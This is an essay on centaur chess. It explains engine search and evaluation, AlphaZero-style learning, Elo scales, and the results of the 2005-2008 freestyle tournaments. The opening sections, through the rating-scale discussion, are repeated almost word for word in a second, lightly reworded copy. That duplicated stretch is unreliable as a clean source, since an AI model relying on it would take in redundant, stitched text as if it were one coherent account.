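# Centaur chess and human collaboration with superhuman game engines

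## How engines, ratings and human-engine teams work

In centaur chess, one or more people and one or more chess programs play together as one side, and a person decides each move. Garry Kasparov, for many years the world's top-rated player, introduced the idea in 1998 as Advanced Chess, a format in which each player may consult a computer during the game. Freestyle chess followed, which was open to people, programs and any combination of them. For some years the best teams beat programs playing alone, but as the programs improved, the teams' advantage shrank until it no longer showed in tournament results. In Go, programs overtook the best professionals only in 2016, and the professionals afterwards made better moves in games they played without assistance.

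The name "centaur" is nearly as old as the format. In *centaur / reverse centaur*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traced it to a December 2001 Usenet discussion, where one participant explained it as man and machine operating as one. Later writers often credit Kasparov with the word, but nobody in the mailing-list thread confirmed that.

### How an engine chooses a move

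An engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon divided this job into search, which works through possible continuations, and evaluation, which assigns a number to a position without looking any further. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of chess research, still uses this division to describe the field. An engine needs both because the continuations multiply quickly. With 30 legal moves at each turn, three moves by each side make 729 million sequences.

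The engine looks ahead to some depth and scores each position it reaches there, giving +1, for example, if White's advantage is worth about a pawn. It then works backwards, keeping the highest score where White is to move and the lowest where Black is to move, since each side will pick the move that is best for it. The score it ends up with for the current position is that of the best move the search has found.

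The engine can skip most of this work. Suppose it has calculated that move A leaves White half a pawn ahead, and then finds that Black can answer move B by winning a knight for nothing. White will prefer A whatever Black's other replies to B are, so the engine doesn't examine them. This method, called alpha-beta search, gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth but examines only a small fraction of the positions.

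For decades, chess engines evaluated positions using what Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, a note from the developers of the leading free engine, describes as a function of chess concepts that experts wrote by hand, then tested and tuned. Such a function can count material or penalise an exposed king. It is worse at assessing advantages that take thirty moves to matter, and if the search stops before then, the program has no other way to detect them. This weakness was the case for a human partner. In Ciancarini and Pareschi's account of the original reasoning, the engine would supply tactical calculation and checking, and the human would supply strategic judgement and longer plans.

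### Why Go needed a different method

Handwritten evaluation never worked well enough in Go. The board has 361 points, and a player may place a stone on almost any empty one, so the first two stones can be placed in 129,960 ways. Chess has only 400 combinations of first move and reply, 20 for each player. Go positions are also harder to judge. A chess program that only counts pieces already has a usable rough evaluation, but Go stones are all alike, and the worth of a group depends on whether it will survive, which may not become clear for another fifty moves. Nobody managed to write rules for judging this, so searching deeper only produced more positions that the program could not evaluate.

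The solution was to have the program learn how to evaluate positions. AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, used neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with internal numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples. DeepMind trained them first on games between strong human players and then on games the program played against itself. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, started with just the rules and learned only from games against itself.

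Programs like AlphaZero learn through a repeated cycle of self-play and training. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's final result. A search uses the probabilities to choose which continuations to examine and the estimates to judge the positions it reaches, which gives a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays whole games against itself this way. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search chose, and its estimates towards the results of the games. The improved network guides the next round of games. No step uses human opinion, so the program can settle on moves that human tradition had dismissed, and it may be able to teach people something.

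AlphaZero still uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mainly explores moves that look promising. But the boundary between calculation and judgment has blurred. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues (2024), whose network learned from positions labelled with engine evaluations and reached grandmaster level without explicit search. What such a network does covers much of what early centaur players considered the human's share of the work.

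### Machine strength from 1997 to 2020

IBM's Deep Blue, a search machine with handwritten evaluation, beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. As AI Impacts points out in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), winning the match did not imply that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall, and the first centaur events took place while the best humans and engines were still close in strength.

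In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals of his generation, by four games to one. In December 2017 AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a chess match. Stockfish's developers then adopted learned evaluation but kept their own alpha-beta search. On 6 August 2020 they added NNUE, a small neural network that runs fast on ordinary processors and evaluates positions for that search. They had trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so its evaluation of a single position approximates the result of searching from that position.

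Stockfish's developers reported that version 12, the first release with the network, would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. Testers usually play each opening as a pair of games, with the colours reversed in the second. Version 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation altogether.

### What a rating measures

Chess players and engine testers both express strength in Elo ratings. The rating system turns the difference d between two ratings into an expected score E, the average number of points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½:

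E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Magnus Carlsen led the world list in December 2026 with 2804, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were each 12 points behind him, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). For Carlsen against Caruana, the rating difference d is 12, so −d/400 = −0.03. Since 10^(−0.03) is about 0.933, Carlsen's expected score E is 1/1.933, or 0.517. The gap makes little difference, since Carlsen should score just under 52 points in 100 games.

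At d = 400 the same arithmetic gives an expected score of 0.909. Stockfish's developers claimed that version 14 was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, a top engine of 2016. That expected score is about 91 points in 100 games, which could come from 82 wins and 18 draws or from 91 wins and 9 losses.

The formula fits real results reasonably well, but not exactly. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists a weak engine called Stash, whose opponents were rated 392 points higher on average. The formula gives an expected score of 9.5%, and Stash scored 9.3%. On another list from the same source, Stockfish 18 scored 63.4%, compared with an expected 60.2%. Neither case is an independent test, since the testers calculate the ratings from the same games.

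### Why engine and human ratings do not share a scale

CCRL is a group of volunteers who play engines against each other and publish the ratings. Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, topped CCRL (2026)'s blitz list of 16 May with a rating of 3792. Stronger versions have appeared since. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 over version 18. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates Stockfish 19 to 5 September 2026.

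Carlsen's 2804 and the engine's 3792 are not on a shared scale, so the difference between them cannot predict how he would score against it. Two groups of players share a scale only if enough games connect them, and leading grandmasters and modern engines hardly ever meet in serious play. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every engine on the list would not change any prediction within it. It would, however, change the formula's result for Carlsen, which at the current gap of 988 is about three points in a thousand games.

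Someone therefore has to set the overall level of an engine rating list. Contributors to the forum thread *Real engine ELO* recall that the Swedish testers' association SSDF lowered its whole list several times, in the early years to match human ratings. The usual date for engines overtaking humans is based on that list. AI Impacts put it at 2006, when SSDF rated the engine Rybka at 2902 and Kasparov had 2851. I would not treat the exact year as certain, because the margin was 51 points and the list's level was set by hand.

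## How engines, ratings and human-engine teams work

In centaur chess, one or more people and one or more chess programs play together as one side, and a person decides each move. Garry Kasparov, for many years the world's top-rated player, introduced the idea in 1998 as Advanced Chess, a format in which each player may consult a computer during the game. Freestyle chess followed, with competitions open to people, programs and any combination of them. For some years the best teams beat programs playing alone, but as the programs improved, the teams' advantage shrank until it no longer showed in tournament results. In Go, programs overtook the best professionals only in 2016, and the professionals afterwards made better moves in games they played without assistance.

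The name "centaur" is nearly as old as the format. In *centaur / reverse centaur*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traced the name to a December 2001 Usenet discussion in which one participant explained it as man and machine operating as one. Later writers often credit Kasparov with the word, but nobody in the mailing-list thread had confirmed that.

### How an engine chooses a move

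An engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon divided this job into search, which works through possible continuations, and evaluation, which assigns a number to a position without looking any further. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of chess research, still uses this division to describe classical engines. An engine needs both search and evaluation because the continuations multiply too quickly to follow them all. With 30 legal moves at each turn, three moves by each side make 729 million sequences.

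The engine looks ahead to some depth and gives each final position a number, such as +1 if White's advantage is worth about a pawn. It then works backwards, keeping the highest number when it is White's turn and the lowest when it is Black's, since each side will choose the move that suits it best. The number it keeps for the current position is the score of the best move it has found.

Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the engine has established that move A leaves White half a pawn ahead, and then finds that after move B Black can win a knight for nothing. The engine skips Black's other replies to B, because White will prefer A anyway. This method, called alpha-beta search, gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth with a small fraction of the computation.

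For decades, engines evaluated positions with a function of chess concepts that experts wrote by hand, then tested and tuned, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, a note from the developers of the leading free engine. Such a function can count material or penalise an exposed king, but it is worse at judging advantages that take thirty moves to matter. If the search stops sooner, nothing else in the program will detect them. This weakness was the case for a human partner. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe the original reasoning as being that the engine would supply tactical calculation and checking, while the human supplied strategic judgement and longer plans.

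### Why Go needed a different method

Handwritten evaluation never worked well enough in Go, which also has far more possible moves than chess. A player may place a stone on almost any empty point of the 361 on the board, so the first two moves can be played in 129,960 ways, compared with 400 in chess. A chess program can get a usable rough evaluation by counting pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and the value of a group depends on whether it will survive, which may not become clear for another fifty moves. Nobody managed to write rules for judging this, so searching deeper only produced more positions that the program could not evaluate.

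The solution was to have the program learn to evaluate positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. Training adjusts the numbers inside these functions using examples. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks first on games between strong human players and then on games the program played against itself. A later program, AlphaZero, used no human games and started with only the rules.

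Programs like AlphaZero learn by playing against themselves. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. A search uses the probabilities to choose which continuations to explore and the estimates to judge the positions it reaches, so it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays whole games this way. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search chose, and its estimates towards the results of the games. The next round of games uses the improved network. Because training uses no human games, the program can settle on moves that human players had traditionally dismissed, and people may be able to learn from it.

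AlphaZero still relies on a selective form of search, Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the tree mainly where the moves look promising. But the line between calculating and judging is now hard to draw. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues (2024), whose network was trained on positions labelled with engine evaluations and reached grandmaster level without explicit search. Such a network does much of what early centaur players considered the human's share of the work.

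### Machine strength from 1997 to 2020

IBM's Deep Blue, a search machine with a handwritten evaluation function, beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that winning the match did not imply that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and won a chess match against Stockfish. On 6 August 2020 Stockfish's developers adopted learned evaluation but kept their own alpha-beta search. They added NNUE, a neural network that runs fast on ordinary processors and evaluates positions for the search. They had trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so evaluating a single position now approximates a result that used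 to require a search.

Stockfish's developers reported that version 12, the first release with a neural network, would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. A game pair is two games played from the same opening, with the colours reversed for the second. Version 16.1 dropped the handwritten evaluation altogether.

### What a rating measures

Chess players and engine testers both express strength in Elo ratings. The difference d between two ratings gives an expected score E, the average number of points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½:

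E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Magnus Carlsen led the world list in December 2026 with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). For Carlsen against Caruana, d = 12 and −d/400 = −0.03. Since 10^(−0.03) is about 0.933, E = 1/1.933, or 0.517. The gap hardly matters, since Carlsen should score just under 52 points in 100 games.

At a rating difference of d = 400, the same arithmetic gives an expected score of 0.909. Stockfish's developers claimed a lead of at least 400 points for version 14 over version 7, a top engine of 2016. Different mixes of results can produce the same score. Over 100 games, 82 wins and 18 draws make 91 points, and so do 91 wins and 9 losses.

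The formula fits real results fairly well but not exactly. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives results from CCRL, a group of volunteers who play engines against each other. Stash, the lowest-rated engine on one list, scored 9.3% against opponents rated an average of 392 points higher; the formula gives 9.5%. On another list, Stockfish 18 scored 63.4%, while the formula gives 60.2%. These results don't test the formula independently, because the testers calculate the ratings from the same games.

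### Why engine and human ratings do not share a scale

Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, came first with a rating of 3792 on the blitz list that CCRL (2026) computed on 16 May. Later versions are stronger. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026, gained up to 44 over version 18.

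Subtracting a human rating from an engine rating does not give a reliable prediction of how the two would score against each other. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every engine on the list would leave all predictions for games between those engines unchanged. Two groups of players share a scale only if enough games connect them, and leading grandmasters and modern engines hardly ever meet in serious play. The 988-point gap between Carlsen's 2804 and the engine rating of 3792 therefore does not establish that he would score about three points in a thousand games, as the formula would predict.

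Somebody therefore has to choose the overall level of an engine rating list. Contributors to the forum thread *Real engine ELO* recall that the Swedish testers' association SSDF lowered its whole list several times, and that it did so in the early years to match human ratings. The usual date for engines overtaking humans rests on that list. AI Impacts put it at 2006, when SSDF rated the engine Rybka at 2902 and Kasparov had 2851. Because people set the list's level by hand, a 51-point margin cannot establish the exact year.

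The size of a point may also differ between rating scales. The Computer Chess Index (2026), another engine list, entered bots on Lichess, a website where people play, and called the two scales "not directly comparable"; in its rough conversion, 100 points on the index are worth about 55 on Lichess. For CCRL, a contributor to the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* suggested a rule of thumb of multiplying a rating by 0.70 and adding 840 to put it on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That lowers 3792 to 3494 and raises Carlsen's expected score from three points in a thousand games to about eighteen. The rule is one forum member's guess, applied here far above any human rating, but it shows how much the expected score depends on the conversion.

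Engine ratings differ between lists. A poster in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* put CCRL's ratings for engines at the level of strong amateurs some 200 to 250 points above CEGT's, and blamed the rating software. Ratings also differ within CCRL, where Stockfish 18 has 4093 on the list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting position, and 3829 on the list for Chess324, a related variant. An engine's strength also depends on its hardware. In *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019), one contributor would have bet on Carlsen against the engine Minic running on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, but on Minic if it had tournament hardware.

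Today's engines are still clearly superhuman, meaning reliably stronger than the best human players, though they make errors. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, the last before the engine added a neural network, could play the human world champion on level terms with a thousandth of his time, or about seven seconds to his two hours. They offered no match as proof, but the estimate doesn't depend on comparing human and engine rating scales, and later versions are much stronger.

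### What a team can add

During a game, the engine shows its preferred moves with their evaluations. The human can play the first choice, have the engine look deeper into a particular line, consult another engine, or override the engine by playing a different move. Before the game, the human may also choose the engine and prepare an opening book, a store of moves to play without calculation. If the human does none of this and accepts every first choice, the team plays exactly as well as the engine.

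Whether the team is "better" depends on what one compares it with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of experiments in many fields, distinguished two standards. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone. Synergy means that it does better than both the human alone and the machine alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi write the same definitions as differences, where P is performance, H the human and A the machine:

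Augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

Synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

The scores below are invented. Each is a number of points from 100 games against the same set of opponents.

| Invented case | Human alone | Engine alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine slightly stronger than the human | 55 | 60 | 70 | +15 | +10 |
| Engine much stronger, human sometimes overrides it | 55 | 90 | 85 | +30 | −5 |
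| Engine much stronger, human always plays its choice | 55 | 90 | 90 | +35 | 0 |

When the engine improves from 60 to 90, augmentation, the team's gain over the unaided human, doubles from 15 to 30 points. But synergy becomes negative, because the human's overrides now leave the team five points below the engine alone. Anyone who measured only augmentation would miss this loss and conclude that the collaboration had improved.

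In real experiments too, human-AI teams on average do better than unaided humans but worse than the better partner alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro and the same co-authors pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI and found that teams beat unaided humans by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, teams fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better partner. These averages are rough because results varied widely between experiments and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only limited human checks. Still, the 2024 review found gains and losses of similar size (0.64 and −0.23) in an almost entirely different set of studies. Only seven of the 84 groups of chess studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped evaluated synergy or complementarity between humans and machines.

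The history of both games raises two separate questions. The first is whether a human improves the machine's decisions. To answer it, one must compare the team with the engine playing alone, and once the engine is the stronger partner, the answer is yes only if there is synergy. The second is whether the machine improves the human's decisions, either during play, as augmentation, or beforehand, through study. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that learning has no natural engine-alone score to compare with, so one measures the human before and after. Go professionals who play better on their own because they have studied with engines have benefited, whether or not they could correct a single engine move. They may even have less to add to a team than before, if they have learned to choose the moves the engine would have chosen anyway.

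## Advanced Chess and the freestyle tournaments, 1998 to 2008

### Kasparov's proposal and the León match

After Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, IBM closed the project and he never got a rematch. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov (2010) recalled that he then asked what would happen if human and machine played as partners. He wanted the partnership to produce better chess than anyone had played before, "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". He did not see it as a way of keeping humans ahead, because he thought computers were bound to overtake people eventually.

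Kasparov played the first match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, they played six games with 60 minutes for each player. Kasparov worked with the program Fritz 5 and Topalov with ChessBase 7.0, and both could call up several engines with a mouse click. In games three and four they consulted only a database of past games, and in the other four only the engines. The match ended 3–3.

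The León events could not show whether a human with an engine was stronger than an engine alone, because both players had similar help and no engine played unaided. ChessBase, the German company behind the Playchess server, made that comparison possible by admitting both centaurs and unaided engines to a one-day blitz event in August 2004 and to larger tournaments from 2005.

### The first PAL/CSS tournament

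The larger events were the eight PAL/CSS tournaments of 2005 to 2008. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi paid for them, the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran them, and everyone played online at Playchess. Entrants could use engines, books, friends or a grandmaster on the telephone, or let an engine play by itself. Most of the surviving reports are by Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who also competed as a centaur under the name Ciron and openly hoped that centaurs would do well.

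ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes the first event. A qualifier with 48 entrants led to an eight-round main tournament with 43, which grandmasters and leading computer teams joined directly. The top eight then played four-game knockout matches. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move, which averaged about 77 seconds per move in a 58-move game. The winner received $10,000.

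Most people expected Hydra, a chess machine with specially configured chips, to win. The tournament's sponsor was also developing it. Two versions entered. The 16-processor version played as Zor_Champ with no human involvement and finished 24th with 3½ points out of 8. The 32-processor version played as Ares01 with some human intervention and finished 16th with 4 points. The Hydra team said it had installed the larger version's software two days before the start and had not fully tested it, but reported no such problem with the smaller version.

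Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Only one, Dieb Fritz, was an engine playing alone, and it ran on a four-processor server. It lost to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) prints one of their games. At move 17 the engine advanced a pawn, which left two of its central pawns fixed on dark squares, blocking its own dark-squared bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until that bishop was almost all the engine had left, and won 30 moves later. The commentator suspected that Kosyrev had foreseen this ending at move 17, which no engine of the time could have calculated. If so, the game clearly shows the division of labour that Kasparov had in mind.

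ChessBase tentatively concluded from results like these on 15 June that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, a team with no titled players won the tournament.

### How ZackS chose its moves

The winning team, ZackS, won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main tournament with 6½ out of 8. It then won the final 2½ to 1½ against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a teammate rated above 2600. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the team as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. Some of the grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player, unaided, would be expected to score about one point in 300 games.

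Many spectators suspected that a grandmaster was secretly helping, perhaps Kasparov, who denied it. The two explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) and stated that no titled player had assisted them. They used three ordinary computers, the fastest an AMD 3200+ and the slowest a 1.6 GHz Pentium. They relied mainly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, and occasionally consulted Junior 7 and Gambit Tiger.

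For each move they began with a short list of candidates, usually three or fewer, taken from their own experience of similar positions or from what the engines agreed on. Stephen and Cramton then divided the list, and each analysed his lines more deeply with an engine. When one found a promising continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They also knew from long observation which kinds of position each engine evaluated badly. Stephen told ChessBase that his main qualification was having played more than 10,000 engine games on the server.

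The third game of the final shows how this knowledge helped them. The first two games were draws, and Dobrov had clearly prepared for their usual opening, so they switched to another in which Stephen had tested ideas in hundreds of engine games. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that he had found in a correspondence game a few months earlier. Opening books listed the position as acceptable for Black because White normally retreated a bishop there. By that move they had more time than at the start, since each move added 15 seconds, while Dobrov had about 54 minutes left.

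At move 23, nearly every engine's first choice was to push the h-pawn, but Stephen and Cramton moved their queen to e3. They thought Black's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, and after the queen move he would first have to put his own queen on a worse square. They pushed the h-pawn one move later, so they had changed the order of two moves rather than rejected the engines' idea. A few moves afterwards Fritz 8 still rated Black slightly better, but by move 34 almost any engine could find a forced win for White.

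According to the same report, the method failed in very complicated positions because the team could not finish its analysis in time. Against Rentner2, a German international master playing with a computer, the team probably had a losing position in one quarter-final game, and in the next it lost an advantage after an argument about what to play.

### Whether a better process explains the win

Kasparov turned this result into the best-known claim about human-machine teams. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces the passage from his 2010 essay, where he wrote, "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. By process he meant skill in "coaching" the computers to look deeply into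 positions.

There is little evidence for either of the claim's two comparisons. ZackS finished well above Hydra in the main tournament, but over only eight games, and the smaller Hydra's score came partly from games against other opponents. The comparison with strong humans rests mainly on the knockout matches. ZackS won one game and drew three in the final, so one worse result would have forced a tie-break or changed the champion.

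A rough calculation shows how much luck can affect an eight-round tournament. Suppose that all 43 entrants were equally strong and that 37% of games were drawn, as in the next year's main tournament. Each team would have about a 2% chance of scoring 6½ or more, and at least one team would do so in more than half of such tournaments. A score of 6½ by an unknown team would therefore prove little. But ZackS had already stood out by winning the qualifier a week earlier. Its score, together with the three match wins that followed, is good evidence that it was better than the average entrant. It is much weaker evidence that its process was better than that of the leading grandmasters.

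Nobody independently measured the quality of the grandmasters' methods. Kasparov inferred that they had used an inferior process from the fact that they lost despite being stronger players, so the result cannot also serve as a test of his explanation. A proper test would have the same people use two methods on the same hardware. The term "weak human" is also not quite right for Cramton and Stephen, who were weak at playing chess unaided but had unusual experience with engines and had prepared their openings thoroughly. An engine playing alone can also use the results of such preparation, since it is done before the game and can be stored in an opening book.

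Their later results were respectable but don't suggest that they had found something other teams lacked. ZackS was not among the eight finalists of the second event. In the fourth, the Zacks account finished last in the main tournament with 1½ points, while Stephen reached the final under another name and shared third place. In July 2007 the ZackS account was 33rd on the freestyle rating list, with a rating of 2616 after 65 rated games. The most successful regular team, Rajlich, had 2740 after 62 games. Under the rating formula, Rajlich would be expected to score about 67 points in 100 games against ZackS.

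Other teams' experience supports a more modest version of Kasparov's claim, that extra people and computers help only if somebody can coordinate them. The Czech team Equidistance used four players and six computers and constantly risked running out of time. Nickel tried playing with a partner in 2006 and afterwards decided that they would each enter alone.

### The winners from 2005 to 2007

The series continued with smaller prize funds of $16,000 and, in most years, a qualifying tournament followed by a round-robin final. These are the first seven winners.

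| Event | Time for each side | Winner | People behind the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, May–June 2005 | 60 min + 15 s per move | ZackS | Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen |
| 2nd, March–April 2006 | 45 min + 5 s | Zor_champ | The sponsor of the Hydra project |
| 3rd, June–July 2006 | 60 min + 15 s | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka, with grandmaster Michal Krasenkov |
| 4th, September–October 2006 | 60 min + 15 s | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek |
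| 5th, March 2007 | 60 min + 15 s | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen |
| 6th, June 2007 | 60 min + 15 s | Rajlich | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich |
| 7th, September 2007 | 90 min + 30 s (as planned) | Anson Williams | Anson Williams |

Few of these winners resemble the amateurs of 2005. Rajlich, who won twice, had written the engine that most of his competitors were using, and both he and his wife were international masters. Nickel denied that the team's second place in the 2006 spring event came from a special version of Rybka and credited the players' strength. But even if Rajlich used the same version as everyone else, he would have known better than anyone when to distrust it. His successes show that an expert on an engine can improve on its play, but they are little evidence that an ordinary user can.

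Xakru's players were strong correspondence players and experienced engine users. In *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (Nickel, 2006), they describe using up to four dual-processor computers with three engines and talking over Skype from cities 250 km apart. They had made no special opening preparation for the final, so opening preparation cannot explain every centaur victory. Dufek contributed ideas about what engines misjudge, and Chytilek tried to keep the positions as confusing as possible.

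Nielsen, the runner-up to Xakru and winner of the next event, was a Danish mathematician rated 2163 who played alone with his computers. An engine that reports only its best move can search deeper than one that also evaluates several alternatives, so he ran Rybka on two machines. He used the faster one, which followed only the best line, to spot distant dangers, and the slower one, which showed two to four moves, to see whether he had a real choice. In the notes that Alkelele posted as *Freestyle report + annotated games*, he drew the lesson "Know Thy Engine!" from an endgame in the fifth event.

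Hardware complicates the comparison here too. Rajlich lent Nielsen his fast machine for the 2006 final, and Nielsen firmly believed that he would have had little chance without it. People who say that a centaur with modest equipment could beat a powerful engine usually have the first event in mind, but later finalists often had very good machines.

### How unaided engines placed

Engines playing alone did much better in the second event than in the first. Nickel (2006) counted 146 entrants in *Freestyle tournament*, only 24 of whom used an engine without intervention throughout. One of these, the Indian programmer Vigi Varkey, won the main tournament with 7½ out of 8, using Rybka on a single Pentium. Of about thirty titled players, including eleven grandmasters, only two were in the first group of qualifiers Nickel reported. In the final, another unaided Rybka took third place, behind Zor_champ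 and Rajlich's team.

The shorter time limit may have favoured engines over centaurs. At 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, a 58-move game allows about 52 seconds per move, compared with 77 under the first event's rules. An engine can use all of that time to calculate, but a centaur also has to read the output, discuss it and decide. Nickel explained in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the organisers intended to restore the longer limit so that humans could "play a more constructive role".

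They did restore it, and none of the about 30 automatic engines in the third event reached the final. This fits the explanation, but Nickel also noted that three unaided Rybkas had reached the tie-breaks and that a different outcome had been equally possible. In the fourth event, Anastasios Kakirdakis's unaided Rybka, playing as Nebula, won the main tournament with 6½ out of 8.

Judging these results fairly requires knowing how many engines entered. If half the entrants are engines, they should take about half the places in the final even if the humans contribute nothing. The reports give enough information to judge this for four events.

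| Event | Entries playing as engines alone | Engines alone among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, 2006 | 24 of 146 | 3 of 8, or 4 if Zor_champ was one |
| 3rd, 2006 | About 30 of more than 100 | 0 of 8 |
| 4th, 2006 | 30% to 50%, by Nielsen's estimate | 2 of 10 |
| 6th, 2007 | About half of 112 | 5 of 10 |

If engines had qualified at the same rate as everyone else, about 12 to 14 of these 36 finalists would have been engines, but the actual number was 10 or 11. The average centaur was therefore only slightly more likely to qualify than an engine playing alone. These counts are approximate because some players changed method during an event, including 25 in the second.

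The best centaurs may still have been better than the best engines, as Nielsen believed. He thought an engine with a good opening book and strong hardware would reach at least an average level, but that winning usually required something more. The list of winners supports him, but the margins were small. In the fourth final, Xakru scored 6 out of 9, and the two unaided engines, Nebula and Jazzled, scored 5 each. The other eight teams, including Xakru, averaged 4.4, so the engines did better than the typical centaur. Nickel pointed out that Nebula would have tied with Xakru if it had won its last game, which it lost.

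The organisers put the case more strongly. ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund* called the combination of man and machine "considerably stronger than pure engines" and reported that automatic play had been technically outlawed since the seventh event. Participants had to enter each move by hand, partly because automatic games often crashed or lost their connection. Because of this rule, one cannot simply add the last two tournaments to the evidence against engines playing alone. The rule also did not ensure that people contributed anything, since a player could enter the engine's first choice every time.

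### Who or what played as Zor_champ

Some later papers state that centaurs won every freestyle event. Whether this is true depends on whether a human helped choose Zor_champ's moves in the second event.

In 2005, the Hydra team confirmed that nobody had intervened in the games played under the name Zor_champ. Before the 2006 final, the introduction to Nickel's report referred to "four pure engines" among the eight finalists. In his text, Nickel names three engine players other than Zor_champ and describes the remaining four teams as centaurs, so Zor_champ, running Hydra on 64 processors, must have been the fourth pure engine.

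The description of Zor_champ's play changed a month after the final. In ChessBase's *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18*, Nickel wrote that "we must assume" Zor_champ had "played as a centaur" and had not relied completely on Hydra. In October he was even more cautious. In *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel (2006) mentioned widespread rumours that Zor_champ used Hydra in centaur style along with other engines, but added that nobody had any details because the player kept his methods to himself.

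The games don't show whether Zor_champ had human help either. In the qualifier that October, it had a won endgame against another engine but moved its pieces aimlessly until it found the winning plan at move 100. Spectators' engines had not seen the plan, though strong humans could. This looks like an engine playing without help, but Zor_champ had only about two minutes left, and a human with so little time might also have missed the plan.

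Zor_champ may have been a centaur in 2006, since Nickel, who knew the freestyle players well, came to think so. But he gave no account from the operator, and the sources from before the final suggest that it was an unaided engine. The reports therefore do not establish that centaurs won every event. They do support the narrower claim that no entry known to have been an unaided engine won the title in the first seven tournaments.

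### Mission Control in 2007

The sixth tournament came closest to a contest between human guidance and sheer computing power. About half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically. One of these engines, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors, was the clear winner of the qualifier (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). Its operator, Sujay Jagannathan, entered it as Mission Control. It won five games, drew three and lost none.

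Jagannathan had used similar hardware in the previous event and finished second from last in the final, after engine bugs and lost connections. He attributed the improvement to fewer bugs, a better opening book and some luck.

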